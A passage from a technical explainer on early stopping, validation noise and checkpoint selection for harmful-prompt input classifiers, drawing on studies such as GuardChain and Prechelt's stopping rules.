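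For example, suppose a classifier gives every verdict with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, for harmful and harmless verdicts alike. Its loss is 0.33, all refinement error. After more training, it is right 94% of the time, but its confidence is 0.999. The loss is now 0.42, of which 0.23 is refinement error and 0.19 is calibration error. Ordinary early stopping would keep the earlier checkpoint, even though the later one discriminates better and needs only a correction to its probabilities.

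To estimate refinement error in practice, Berta and colleagues use the fact that it equals the lowest loss that any relabelling of the classifier's probabilities could reach. A search over all possible relabellings would overfit a finite validation set, so they allow only temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a single number $\beta$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

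At each check, the program finds the $\beta$ that gives the lowest validation loss, records that loss and resumes training from the unchanged model. In the example above, a $\beta$ of about 0.4 turns 0.999 into 0.94. Temperature scaling does not change AUC, because a positive $\beta$ preserves the order of the scores.

The same calculation leads to a different conclusion for the two checkpoints in the first table. With the best $\beta$ for each, their losses are 0.16 and 0.33, so the later one is still clearly worse. It ranks six harmful prompts below the harmless ones, and scaling can't fix that.

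In a linear probe, the two kinds of error need not improve together, because the direction of the weight vector determines how the probe ranks prompts, while its length determines how extreme the probabilities are. If training doubles the length without changing the direction, every log-odds value doubles (ignoring any constant term) and the ranking stays the same. Berta and colleagues proved for a simplified form of logistic regression that the two errors reach their minimum at different strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small.

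They also tested the method on real data. They trained two image networks ten times on each of three datasets, holding back 10% of the training images for validation. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test loss, and stopping on the scaled loss generally lowered it further. Stopping on accuracy gave less consistent results. On tables of numerical and categorical data, the method helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results for smaller or easier datasets were noisy. The method also often gave better accuracy and AUC than stopping on the ordinary loss.

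None of these experiments used text. According to the paper, temperature scaling needs a second parameter that shifts all the log-odds by a constant when one class is much more common than the other. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, so a developer with a realistic validation set would probably need this second parameter.

### When to stop

Suppose a developer monitors the validation loss and gets the following values. The third row gives the number of checks since the lowest loss so far, and the last row gives the percentage by which the current loss exceeds it.

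| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Checks since the best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Excess over the best (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

With a patience of two, training ends at check 5 and the developer keeps the checkpoint from check 3. With a patience of three, training continues through the temporary rise in loss at checks 4 and 5, reaches a lower loss at check 6 and ends at check 9, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from check 6. The extra patience lowers the loss from 0.30 to 0.29 and makes the run 80% longer. The effect of patience also depends on how often the developer checks. With a patience of three, training stops after 300 steps without improvement if checks are 100 steps apart, and after 3,000 if they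 are 1,000 steps apart.

Patience ignores the size of an increase, so a loss of 0.301 counts against the run as much as one of 0.40. An older rule uses the size instead. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, defined the generalisation loss at epoch $t$ as the percentage by which the current validation error $E_{va}(t)$ exceeds the lowest so far, $E_{opt}(t)$:

$$GL(t)=100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)}-1\right)$$

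Training stops when $GL(t)$, shown in the last row of the table, exceeds a fixed limit $\alpha$. It stops at check 4 with a limit of 1, 2 or 3%, and at check 5 with a limit of 5%. Prechelt tested all four limits, and here they all lead to the checkpoint from check 3. A limit of 10% would let training continue to check 8 and lead to the checkpoint from check 6.

Prechelt tested two other kinds of rule. One stops after the error has risen at several measurements in a row. On this run it gives the same results as patience, but any small dip would restart its count, while patience restarts only after a new best. The other divides the generalisation loss by a measure of how fast the training error is still changing, on the theory that a network still learning quickly may recover from a temporary rise in error.

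Validation error often rises temporarily during training before falling again. In Prechelt's chapter *Early Stopping*, one validation curve has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at around epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have given a validation error only 1.1% higher than that lowest point.

Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 runs on 12 problems. The slowest rule took about four times as long as the fastest and had a test error about 4% lower, in relative terms. The fastest rules matched the best result of the run about 60% of the time and the slowest about 80%. These networks had at most 32 units in a layer and the largest dataset had 7,200 examples, so the figures won't carry over to a guard model. Prechelt's advice to stop early unless a small improvement justifies a much longer run makes sense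 for a guard model with billions of parameters. For a probe that trains in minutes, the developer might as well run the full schedule, save every checkpoint and choose among them afterwards.

### Stopping and choosing may need different scores

Early stopping uses the same score to choose the best checkpoint and to decide when training ends, which limits the checkpoints available to choose from. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, examined these two uses separately. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image collections. They recorded validation and test scores after every epoch. For each score, they then compared the best checkpoint from the whole run with the best one available if training had stopped with a patience of 20 epochs.

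The gap for each choice is the difference between its test score and the best test score anywhere in the run, as a share of the best. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap, so 95% of results were at least this good. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes. C-Loss is a loss with an upper limit, which keeps any single mistake from dominating the average. All the networks in the table were trained with cross-entropy.

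| Data and measure of success | Checkpoints available | Chosen by cross-entropy | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by the measure itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Whole run | 31.2% | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Until patience ran out | 33.5% | 38.7% | 43.4% |
| Tabular, accuracy | Whole run | 12.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| Tabular, accuracy | Until patience ran out | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
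| Images, accuracy | Whole run | 18.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Images, accuracy | Until patience ran out | 18.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

On the tabular data, choosing by macro-F1 gave the smallest gap when the whole run was available and the largest when macro-F1 also decided when to stop. A likely reason is that F1 and accuracy change in steps. The smallest of these datasets leaves about 135 examples for validation, so each step in accuracy is at least 0.7 points. Accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and Apicella and colleagues did not count a tie as an improvement. The loss reflects smaller changes, so the run continues when the loss is monitored instead.

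For the images, by contrast, cross-entropy was a poor guide even with every checkpoint available, while C-Loss did well. This fits the earlier example, where six confident mistakes produced nearly all the loss. C-Loss has an upper limit, which avoids that problem. But no score, including C-Loss, was best under both procedures across all three training losses and all three measures of success in the study.

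The comparison puts early stopping at a disadvantage, because a patience of 20 is very short for a run of up to 20,000 epochs. The gaps are probably also somewhat too large, since the best test score in a long run is partly luck. Still, a developer can easily act on the main finding by monitoring the loss with a long patience to decide when to stop, then ranking the saved checkpoints by recall at the intended false-positive rate. Apicella and colleagues did not test this combination, though they suggest separate scores for stopping and for choosing a checkpoint as future work. They also did not test AUC, text or transformers, the type of network behind most guard models.

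### Evidence from fine-tuned language models

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) study a setting closer to that of a guard model in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and common-sense questions, saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run and compared several ways of choosing one. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, so the choice mattered, at least in principle.

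The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32 points). In these 75 runs, developers would have done better to keep the final model.

The team also tried two rules based on the models' generated answers. The first picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers to the validation questions. The second, which needs no labels, finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints and picks the checkpoint whose answers match these most often. The table shows the results for 60 of the mathematics runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

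| Rule for choosing | Gain from using over 300 validation examples instead of 32 (points) | Gain over choosing by loss (points) | Gain over the last checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Most agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

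More validation data improved both answer-based rules, and both did better than choosing by loss, but neither was clearly better than using the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions, with the protocol fixed in advance, and found the same pattern. Increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 questions raised the accuracy of the first rule's choices by 0.87 points, but its gain over the last checkpoint was only 0.09 points (interval −0.06 to 0.22).

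Choosing a checkpoint could still help, since these intervals are compatible with a gain of a few tenths of a point. The runs were also short, between 249 and 756 training steps, so the last checkpoint may not have had time to deteriorate. The results could be quite different for a guard model that has trained for too long.

The result for validation loss may also depend on the task. In these experiments, the loss covers every word of a worked solution, while accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a model can get worse at predicting the wording and still solve more problems. There is less room for this mismatch in a guard model that replies with a single word than in one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which more closely resembles the models in this study.

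Unlabelled prompts are plentiful, so the agreement rule is easy to apply to input classifiers. However, checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, and a mistake that most of them make won't show up in a vote among them.

Neither this study nor that of Apicella and colleagues included a safety classifier, but together they are good reason to treat the last checkpoint as a baseline that any other choice should beat on fresh data.

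### Noise in the validation score

Small differences between checkpoints often mean nothing. If a classifier catches 90% of 200 harmful validation prompts, the standard error of its recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}}=0.021$$

which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points. Narrowing this to 1 point would take about 3,500 harmful prompts. If 7.3% of the prompts are harmful, as in ToxicChat, the developer would have to label about 47,000 prompts to find them.

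Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts is more precise than these intervals suggest, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose checkpoint A catches 180 of the 200 and checkpoint B catches 184. If they disagree on only ten prompts, with B catching seven and A catching three, the difference is 2 percentage points, plus or minus about 3. Treating the two results as unrelated would give plus or minus 5.6. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so the comparison doesn't show that B is better.

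The noise is worse when prompts share an origin. If the 200 prompts are ten variants each of 20 jailbreak templates, and the classifier tends to catch either all the variants of a template or none, the developer effectively has only 20 observations. The interval for a recall of 90% is then about plus or minus 13 points. A developer who splits the data by template therefore needs many templates in the validation set, not just many prompts.

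Large validation sets make the stopping point more reliable. In *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017), training runs that used 10,000 images for validation stopped roughly when test loss was lowest.

The noise also inflates the score of the selected checkpoint, as in the earlier example of ten equally good ones, and the inflation grows with the number of candidates. If every checkpoint has a true recall of 90% and is tested on 200 prompts, the best of ten independent results averages about 93%, and the best of 100 about 95%. Checking more often or choosing among many random starting points therefore makes the problem worse.

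Chang and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their evaluation questions in half, choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scoring it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the other half, so nearly all the apparent gain came from reusing the same questions.

### Choosing on the test set

When developers use the test set to choose a checkpoint, they publish this inflated score as their result. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found this practice in intrusion detection research, a related field of security. The systems they examined learn how a computer's programs, files and network connections normally behave and raise an alarm when something deviates. Four of nine released implementations used the attack labels in the test data to select a model or a threshold.

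The team measured the effect on two detectors, Orthrus and Velox. They trained each one 40 times on each of two datasets and evaluated seven checkpoints per run. Their measure, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attack campaigns a detector finds at each level of precision.

| Detector and dataset | Best checkpoint by test score | Epoch chosen from the other 39 runs | Last checkpoint |
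|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Keeping the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered the results by 0.16 to 0.33, a drop of more than 40% in every row. The middle column shows whether this happened because the last checkpoint was overtrained and an earlier epoch was generally better. For each run, Moon and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest average test score in the other 39 runs. The results were close to those of the last checkpoint, so no earlier epoch was generally better. Most of the advantage came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to do well in that run.

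Such a large effect from only seven checkpoints is unusual. Across 30 configurations in the same study, the last checkpoint scored lower in 26, with a median drop of 0.032. Test-set selection led to overestimates of both detectors but didn't change their ranking on either dataset. It might change the ranking of detectors whose scores are closer.

The study also shows that a threshold can depend on very little data. One of the detectors raises an alarm when a score exceeds the highest score in its harmless validation data. When the team computed this threshold from small samples of that data, the median number of false alarms on the test data rose from 2 to 464, with no change to the model. Metrics such as recall at a fixed false-positive rate also depend on the few highest scores in the harmless data, though less so if the rate is not close to zero.

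### How far the choice can be from the best checkpoint

A simple bound connects the accuracy of the validation score to the quality of the checkpoint it selects. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, a paper on fine-tuning language models without losing their earlier abilities, use it to justify early stopping. Let $R(t)$ be the true error of checkpoint $t$, averaged over all the traffic the classifier will receive, and let $\hat R(t)$ be its error on the validation set. Call the checkpoint with the lowest validation error $t^*$ and the one with the lowest true error $t_{\text{opt}}$. If the validation error is within $\varepsilon$ of the true error at every checkpoint, then

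$$R(t^*)-R(t_{\text{opt}})\le 2\varepsilon$$

To prove this, add and subtract the validation errors of the two checkpoints:

$$R(t^*)-R(t_{\text{opt}})=\left[R(t^*)-\hat R(t^*)\right]+\left[\hat R(t^*)-\hat R(t_{\text{opt}})\right]+\left[\hat R(t_{\text{opt}})-R(t_{\text{opt}})\right]$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $t^*$ has the lowest validation error. The other two brackets are each at most $\varepsilon$ by assumption, so the sum is at most $2\varepsilon$.

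The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. If two checkpoints have true errors of 10% and 14% and $\varepsilon$ is 2 points, both may have a validation error of 12%. A developer who then picks the worse checkpoint gets a true error 4 points higher than the better one's, which is exactly $2\varepsilon$.

In practice the loss is often much smaller, because the outer brackets have opposite signs when the validation set is wrong about both checkpoints in the same direction. An error that all checkpoints share makes $\varepsilon$ large, but it cancels out of the sum and doesn't change which checkpoint is chosen.

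Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a rough idea of the size of $\varepsilon$. With $n$ independently drawn validation prompts and $K$ checkpoints, the following value holds for all the checkpoints at once with a probability of at least 95%:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 20 checkpoints and 2,000 prompts, the formula gives 4.1 percentage points, so the chosen checkpoint's error rate is at most 8.2 points above the lowest. Halving that bound takes four times as many prompts. The formula applies to error rates because they lie between 0 and 1, but not to cross-entropy, which a single confident mistake can raise by any amount.

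The guarantee covers only the checkpoints a run has produced. With a patience of two, the worked run above ended at check 5, so the developer could not have selected the better checkpoint at check 6, however large the validation set. The formula also assumes that the validation prompts come from the same traffic the classifier will screen. If they don't, $\varepsilon$ can stay large no matter how many prompts the developer collects.

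## How the stopping point affects inputs the validation set lacks

A developer with enough familiar validation prompts can rank checkpoints almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still keep the wrong one for new inputs. This happens when the difference in error between familiar and new inputs changes during training.

### When the gap changes the choice

Let $R(t)$ be the true error of checkpoint $t$ on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{new}}(t)$ its error on new ones. The gap between them is

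$$d(t)=R_{\text{new}}(t)-R(t)$$

As before, $t^*$ is the checkpoint with the lowest validation error, and the validation error is within $\varepsilon$ of $R(t)$ at every checkpoint. Call the checkpoint with the lowest error on new inputs $t'$. The excess error from keeping $t^*$ instead is

$$R_{\text{new}}(t^*)-R_{\text{new}}(t')=\left[R(t^*)-R(t')\right]+d(t^*)-d(t')\le 2\varepsilon+d(t^*)-d(t')$$

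The bracket is at most $2\varepsilon$ because the earlier proof applies to any rival checkpoint, not only the best one. If the gap is the same at every checkpoint, the last two terms cancel. The developer then chooses a checkpoint as well for new inputs as for familiar ones, but still underestimates the error on new inputs by the whole gap.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, the validation set is large enough to make $\varepsilon$ negligible, so the developer keeps the later checkpoint.

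| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar inputs | 6% | 5% |
| Case 1: error on new inputs | 22% | 29% |
| Case 1: gap (points) | 16 | 24 |
| Case 2: error on new inputs | 22% | 21% |
| Case 2: gap (points) | 16 | 16 |

In case 1, the choice raises the error on new inputs by 7 points. The bound is 8 points because it ignores the 1-point gain on familiar inputs. In case 2, the choice is right, but a developer who expects a 5% error on new inputs gets 21%.

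A later checkpoint is better on new inputs if the gap between error on new inputs and error on familiar ones grows by less than the familiar error falls. Early in training, the familiar error may fall by 10 points between checks, so a slightly larger gap doesn't change which checkpoint is better. Early stopping picks a checkpoint near the minimum of the familiar error, where that error hardly changes and a change of one or two points in the gap can decide which checkpoint is better on new inputs.

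How much this matters also depends on the share $q$ of new inputs in the traffic. In case 1, the later checkpoint removes $1-q$ points of overall error on familiar inputs and adds $7q$ points on new ones, so it lowers the overall error only if $q$ is below 1/8. A product with 5% new inputs would be better off with the later checkpoint if all mistakes were equally harmful. But attackers look for inputs that a classifier handles badly, so errors on new inputs may deserve more weight than the share of such inputs in past traffic suggests.

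### GuardChain

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several input classifiers for their GuardChain pipeline. They trained one with early stopping and scored another at successive checkpoints, so the study is relevant to both the validation estimate and the choice of stopping point.

The researchers collected 43,523 distinct prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them harmful, and built three tests. For the familiar test, they split the prompts from all nine sources at random. For the source-shifted test, they trained and validated on four sources and tested on the other five, which include AdvBench and HarmBench. The obfuscated test uses familiar prompts with spelling errors, invisible characters and digits in place of letters.

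The classifier with early stopping was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs are counts of words and short character sequences, with less weight on those that are common across prompts. Majhi and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 trees with a patience of 50. LightGBM reached an F1 of 0.966 on the familiar test and 0.256 on the source-shifted one. Those scores appear with the paper's list of thresholds. The main results give 0.968 and 0.412, and Majhi and colleagues do not explain the difference. LightGBM missed most of the new attacks by either figure, and in the main results its recall fell from 96% to 26%.

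Many of the misses were confident. GuardChain sends a prompt to a second model only if LightGBM's score is between 0.35 and 0.65. According to Majhi and colleagues, 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks from new sources, or 72%, received harmless verdicts too confident to be sent on. The figure appears to be lower, because by their own counts the second model caught 397 of these 2,307 attacks, so LightGBM's scores for those must have been in that range. That leaves at most 1,910 confident misses, or 60%. The likely cause is that LightGBM learned nothing about words missing from its training data, so an attack made up of such words gave it no evidence of harm.

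Early stopping did not reveal this because the validation prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The result shows how badly such a validation set can overestimate a classifier's performance. Majhi and colleagues did not report LightGBM's scores with fewer or more trees, so it is unclear whether a different stopping point would have been better.

Another of their experiments comes closer to answering that question. They trained a logistic regression, a simpler classifier, on the words and word pairs most closely associated with the labels, and varied how many of these it could use.

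| Number of words and word pairs | 10 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, familiar test | 0.784 | 0.896 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| F1, source-shifted test | 0.009 | 0.347 | 0.392 | 0.276 | 0.303 |

A developer who relied on the score for familiar sources would use all 20,000 features, although 500 gave a better F1 on new sources. Adding features differs from training for longer, but both let a model fit its training data more closely. Beyond 500 features, the pattern resembles case 1 above.

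#### Scores by checkpoint

Majhi and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a language model with about 130 million parameters that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. They trained it for three epochs on hate speech, toxic comments and personal information in the first phase, then for five epochs on jailbreaks and obfuscated prompts in the second. The table gives the model's F1 on four test sets.

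| Checkpoint | Familiar | Source-shifted | Obfuscated | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first phase | 0.032 | 0.106 | 0.697 | 0.628 |
| Second phase, epoch 1 | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.892 | 0.303 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.923 | 0.285 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 0.301 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.927 | 0.293 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.962 | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.287 |

Toxicity detection collapsed in the second phase through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an ability learned earlier. Nearly all of the drop came in the first epoch, so the choice between the third and fifth epochs made little difference. Keeping some toxic comments in the second training set would probably have helped more than stopping sooner.

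On the three jailbreak tests, F1 rose or held steady from one epoch to the next. It is tempting to conclude that longer training helped with new sources, but the source-shifted test contains only 100 harmless prompts among 3,296. A program that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 97% on it, for an F1 of 0.985. Mamba scored slightly less than this after three epochs and barely more after five. Recall and the false-positive rate are more informative:

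| Classifier | Familiar: recall | Familiar: false-positive rate | Source-shifted: recall | Source-shifted: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 2% | 26.0% | 3% |
| Mamba, epoch 3 | 95.6% | 4% | 97.5% | 42% |
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard got an F1 of 0.984 on the source-shifted test by flagging every prompt. Mamba distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent, with a balanced accuracy of about 78%, compared with 62% for LightGBM. But Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, and that rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way because the sample is so small.

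The paper gives this false-positive rate only for the third epoch, so the later rise in F1 is hard to interpret. The final score of 0.986 could result from 10 false alarms and 79 missed attacks, or from 90 false alarms and no missed attacks.

The "new" sources may not have been new to Mamba. Majhi and colleagues ran all three tests on the same checkpoint, and the training data for the familiar test include all nine sources. They do not make clear whether they removed the five test sources from Mamba's second phase of training. When they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-2B on the four training sources alone, its F1 on the source-shifted test was 0.795, compared with 0.997 after training on a mixture of all nine. Most of the test prompts were probably in that mixture, since the team divided it at random. Mamba's second phase also included obfuscated prompts, so the obfuscated test was not new to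 it.

Majhi and colleagues first kept the checkpoint from the third epoch because it had the highest average F1 over seven test sets. When they repeated the selection with validation data, they chose a checkpoint from the middle of the fifth epoch. Its F1 was within about 0.001 of the best available on each jailbreak test and within 0.019 on toxicity. Validation worked well on the jailbreak tests, but those tests probably resembled the training data.

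A cleaner experiment would score every checkpoint of one classifier on prompts from sources absent from its training data, including at least several hundred harmless prompts. It would also repeat the training run with different random seeds to separate the effect of training time from chance.

### Evidence from other tasks

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained language models for much longer than usual and tested them on tasks that were not in their training data. They used two text simulations, ALFWorld for household chores and ScienceWorld for school science. In ALFWorld, the training tasks include cleaning an object and putting it away, while the harder test tasks include heating or cooling one. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on successful examples of the easier tasks for up to 50 epochs and tested it every five epochs.

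In ALFWorld, the validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose. Success on the hard tasks often kept improving long afterwards, and in some settings it was highest near the end of the run. The pattern in ScienceWorld was similar. Ferraz and colleagues therefore dropped early stopping on validation loss for their main experiments and trained for a fixed 10 epochs in ALFWorld and 30 in ScienceWorld.

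The researchers call these findings preliminary, and some runs had sharp drops late in training. ALFWorld has only 61 hard test tasks, so a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

Success on new examples of the easy tasks also kept rising after the loss started rising, so the loss was a poor guide even to performance on the kind of task used to compute it. An agent can complete a chore through a different sequence of actions from the one in the example, but the loss penalises every departure. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against using the loss to decide when to stop than for a change in the gap between familiar and new tasks. A developer who monitored success on easy tasks would probably have trained for longer and often done better on the hard ones too. An input classifier gives a single yes-or-no verdict, so it has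 no alternative sequences of actions, but its loss can also rise from overconfidence alone.

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) is a larger comparison, covering more than 20,000 image and text classifiers. The classifiers differ in their settings, not only in training time, so the evidence on stopping points is indirect. As accuracy on familiar data increased, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose linearly, rose at an increasing rate, or levelled off, depending on the dataset. For text classifiers trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), further gains on familiar data brought little improvement on unfamiliar data.

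In all three patterns the gap may change, but choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data is still reasonable. The exception was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts one label in training and the opposite label in the test. A model that relies more on colour therefore does better in validation and worse in the test. An input classifier that relies on the style of its training prompts could fail in the same way.

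The same study shows that models can score equally well on a validation set of familiar data but differ on unfamiliar data. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, did about as well as simpler ones on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data in 10 of 12 tasks. When Naganuma and colleagues compared models with equal accuracy on familiar data, those trained with the simpler optimisers did better on unfamiliar data in 11 of the 12 tasks.

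The choice of checkpoint can also affect whether a system notices that an input is unfamiliar, which matters if the developer wants to send unusual prompts for further checks. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022), Colombo, Gomes and colleagues fine-tuned three kinds of text encoder with three random seeds and saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. They point out that checkpoint and seed both affect how well methods detect unfamiliar text, and that most earlier comparisons had used a single trained model. A developer who relies on such a method should test it on the checkpoint they will deploy.

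### Why longer training can help or hurt

The same validation curve can go with improvement on new inputs or with decline. Suppose a classifier relies on two cues. One is the meaning $m$ of the request, which indicates harm in every source. The other is its style $s$, such as a role-play opening that only the harmful training examples have. Each cue is $+1$ if it points to harm and $-1$ if it doesn't, and the classifier combines them with the weights $a$ and $b$:

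$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b\,s$$

For a familiar harmful prompt, both cues are $+1$, so the log-odds are $a+b$. A new attack phrased as a plain question has the meaning of a harmful prompt but the style of a harmless one, so its log-odds are $a-b$. The table shows two training runs with invented weights.

| | Weight on meaning, $a$ | Weight on style, $b$ | Probability of harm, familiar attack | Probability of harm, new attack |
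|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, early | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Run 1, late | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Run 2, early | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Run 2, late | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

At a threshold of 0.5, longer training makes the classifier miss the new attack in run 1 and catch it in run 2. Both runs give the same probabilities for familiar prompts, so a validation set of familiar prompts cannot distinguish them, whatever its size and whichever score the developer monitors.

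Whether longer training makes a classifier rely more on a prompt's meaning or on its style probably depends on what is left to learn after the easiest cues. If style alone leaves some training prompts misclassified, those prompts keep adding to the loss, and further training pushes the model to use meaning. If the training data contain no harmless role play and no harmful plain questions, nothing corrects the reliance on style, and longer training may only strengthen it.

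Fine-tuning a language model into a guard model can also overwrite what it had already learned about topics and languages missing from the safety data, much as Mamba's second phase overwrote what it had learned about toxicity. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. The probe can still come to rely on the wrong features, but the information about other topics remains in the activations for a later probe to use.

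Recall and false positives can also rise together, as they did in Szczepaniak and colleagues' detector. Whether longer training helps then depends on the mix of traffic. In an invented example, further training raises recall on new attacks from 70% to 85% and the false-positive rate on new harmless prompts from 2% to 6%. On a test set that is half harmful, the error rate falls from 16% to 10.5%. If only 1% of the new traffic is harmful, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 6.1%. In 10,000 prompts from this traffic, the later checkpoint catches 15 more attacks and raises 396 more false alarms. Developers should therefore look at results on new harmful and harmless prompts separately.

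### Which data should decide when to stop

The developer can base the choice of checkpoint on familiar data, on a source left out of training, on a mixture of the two, or on whichever group of prompts has the highest error. The table gives invented error rates for four checkpoints.

| Error on | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 8% | 6% | 5% | **4%** |
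| Held-out source A | 24% | **20%** | 22% | 27% |
| Held-out source B | 30% | 29% | **24%** | 26% |
| All prompts pooled, 80% of them familiar | 11.8% | 9.7% | 8.6% | **8.5%** |
| Average of the three groups | 20.7% | 18.3% | **17.0%** | 19.0% |
| Worst group | 30% | 29% | **24%** | 27% |

Developers usually validate on familiar prompts because they have plenty of them. In research on image classifiers, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) used a version of this rule for data from several domains, such as photographs and sketches. As Naganuma and colleagues describe it, the developer holds back part of each training domain and keeps the model with the highest average accuracy on those parts. That average covers only domains the model has trained on. In the table, validating on familiar prompts selects checkpoint 4, which is worse than checkpoint 3 on both held-out sources.

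Testing on a held-out source comes closer to measuring what the developer wants to know. The bound then depends on the gap between that source and future traffic, which may change less during training than the gap between familiar data and future traffic. However, a held-out source may be small. With 20 checkpoints and only 200 prompts, the earlier formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of 12.9 points, about three times the figure for 2,000 prompts. The formula is pessimistic, but noise in a small source can still easily lead the developer to choose a poor checkpoint. The source can also be unrepresentative. In the table, selecting on source A leads to a checkpoint that does badly on source B.

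Some developers test on data from separate sources. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on the toolset that includes Prompt Guard 2, describes a private benchmark built from datasets the team had not used in training. Such a test corrects the estimate of how well the classifier generalises, but it does not change which checkpoint was chosen.

Adding held-out prompts to the validation set has little effect if familiar prompts still outnumber them. In the table, the pooled error leads to the same checkpoint as familiar data alone, while giving each group equal weight leads to checkpoint 3. A developer who knows roughly how common each kind of input is in the traffic can estimate the overall error by weighting the groups by those shares. But the shares describe past traffic, and an attacker who discovers that one kind of prompt gets through can send only that kind.

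Selecting a model by its accuracy on the worst group can catch errors that barely affect the overall score. Naganuma and colleagues did this for CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. They grouped the comments by which of eight demographic identities they mention and kept the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. For an input classifier, the groups should separate harmful from harmless prompts within each source. In the GuardChain study, this would have revealed that Mamba misclassified 42% of the harmless prompts in the source-shifted test. Those errors hardly affected its F1 because harmless prompts made up only 3% of the test.

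The worst group's score is noisy because it is the highest of several uncertain error rates. If a checkpoint has a true error rate of 20% on each of four groups and the developer tests it on 100 prompts from each, the highest measured rate will average about 24%. A single mislabelled or very difficult group can also determine which checkpoint is chosen. Groups of several hundred prompts reduce the noise, and a developer can merge sources that are too small.

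If storage allows, the developer can train well past the point where loss on familiar data is lowest, save every checkpoint, and choose one after plotting each group's error over time. If all the curves are lowest at about the same point, familiar data would have been enough to make the choice. If they are not, as in the table, the average or worst result over several held-out sources is a better basis for it.

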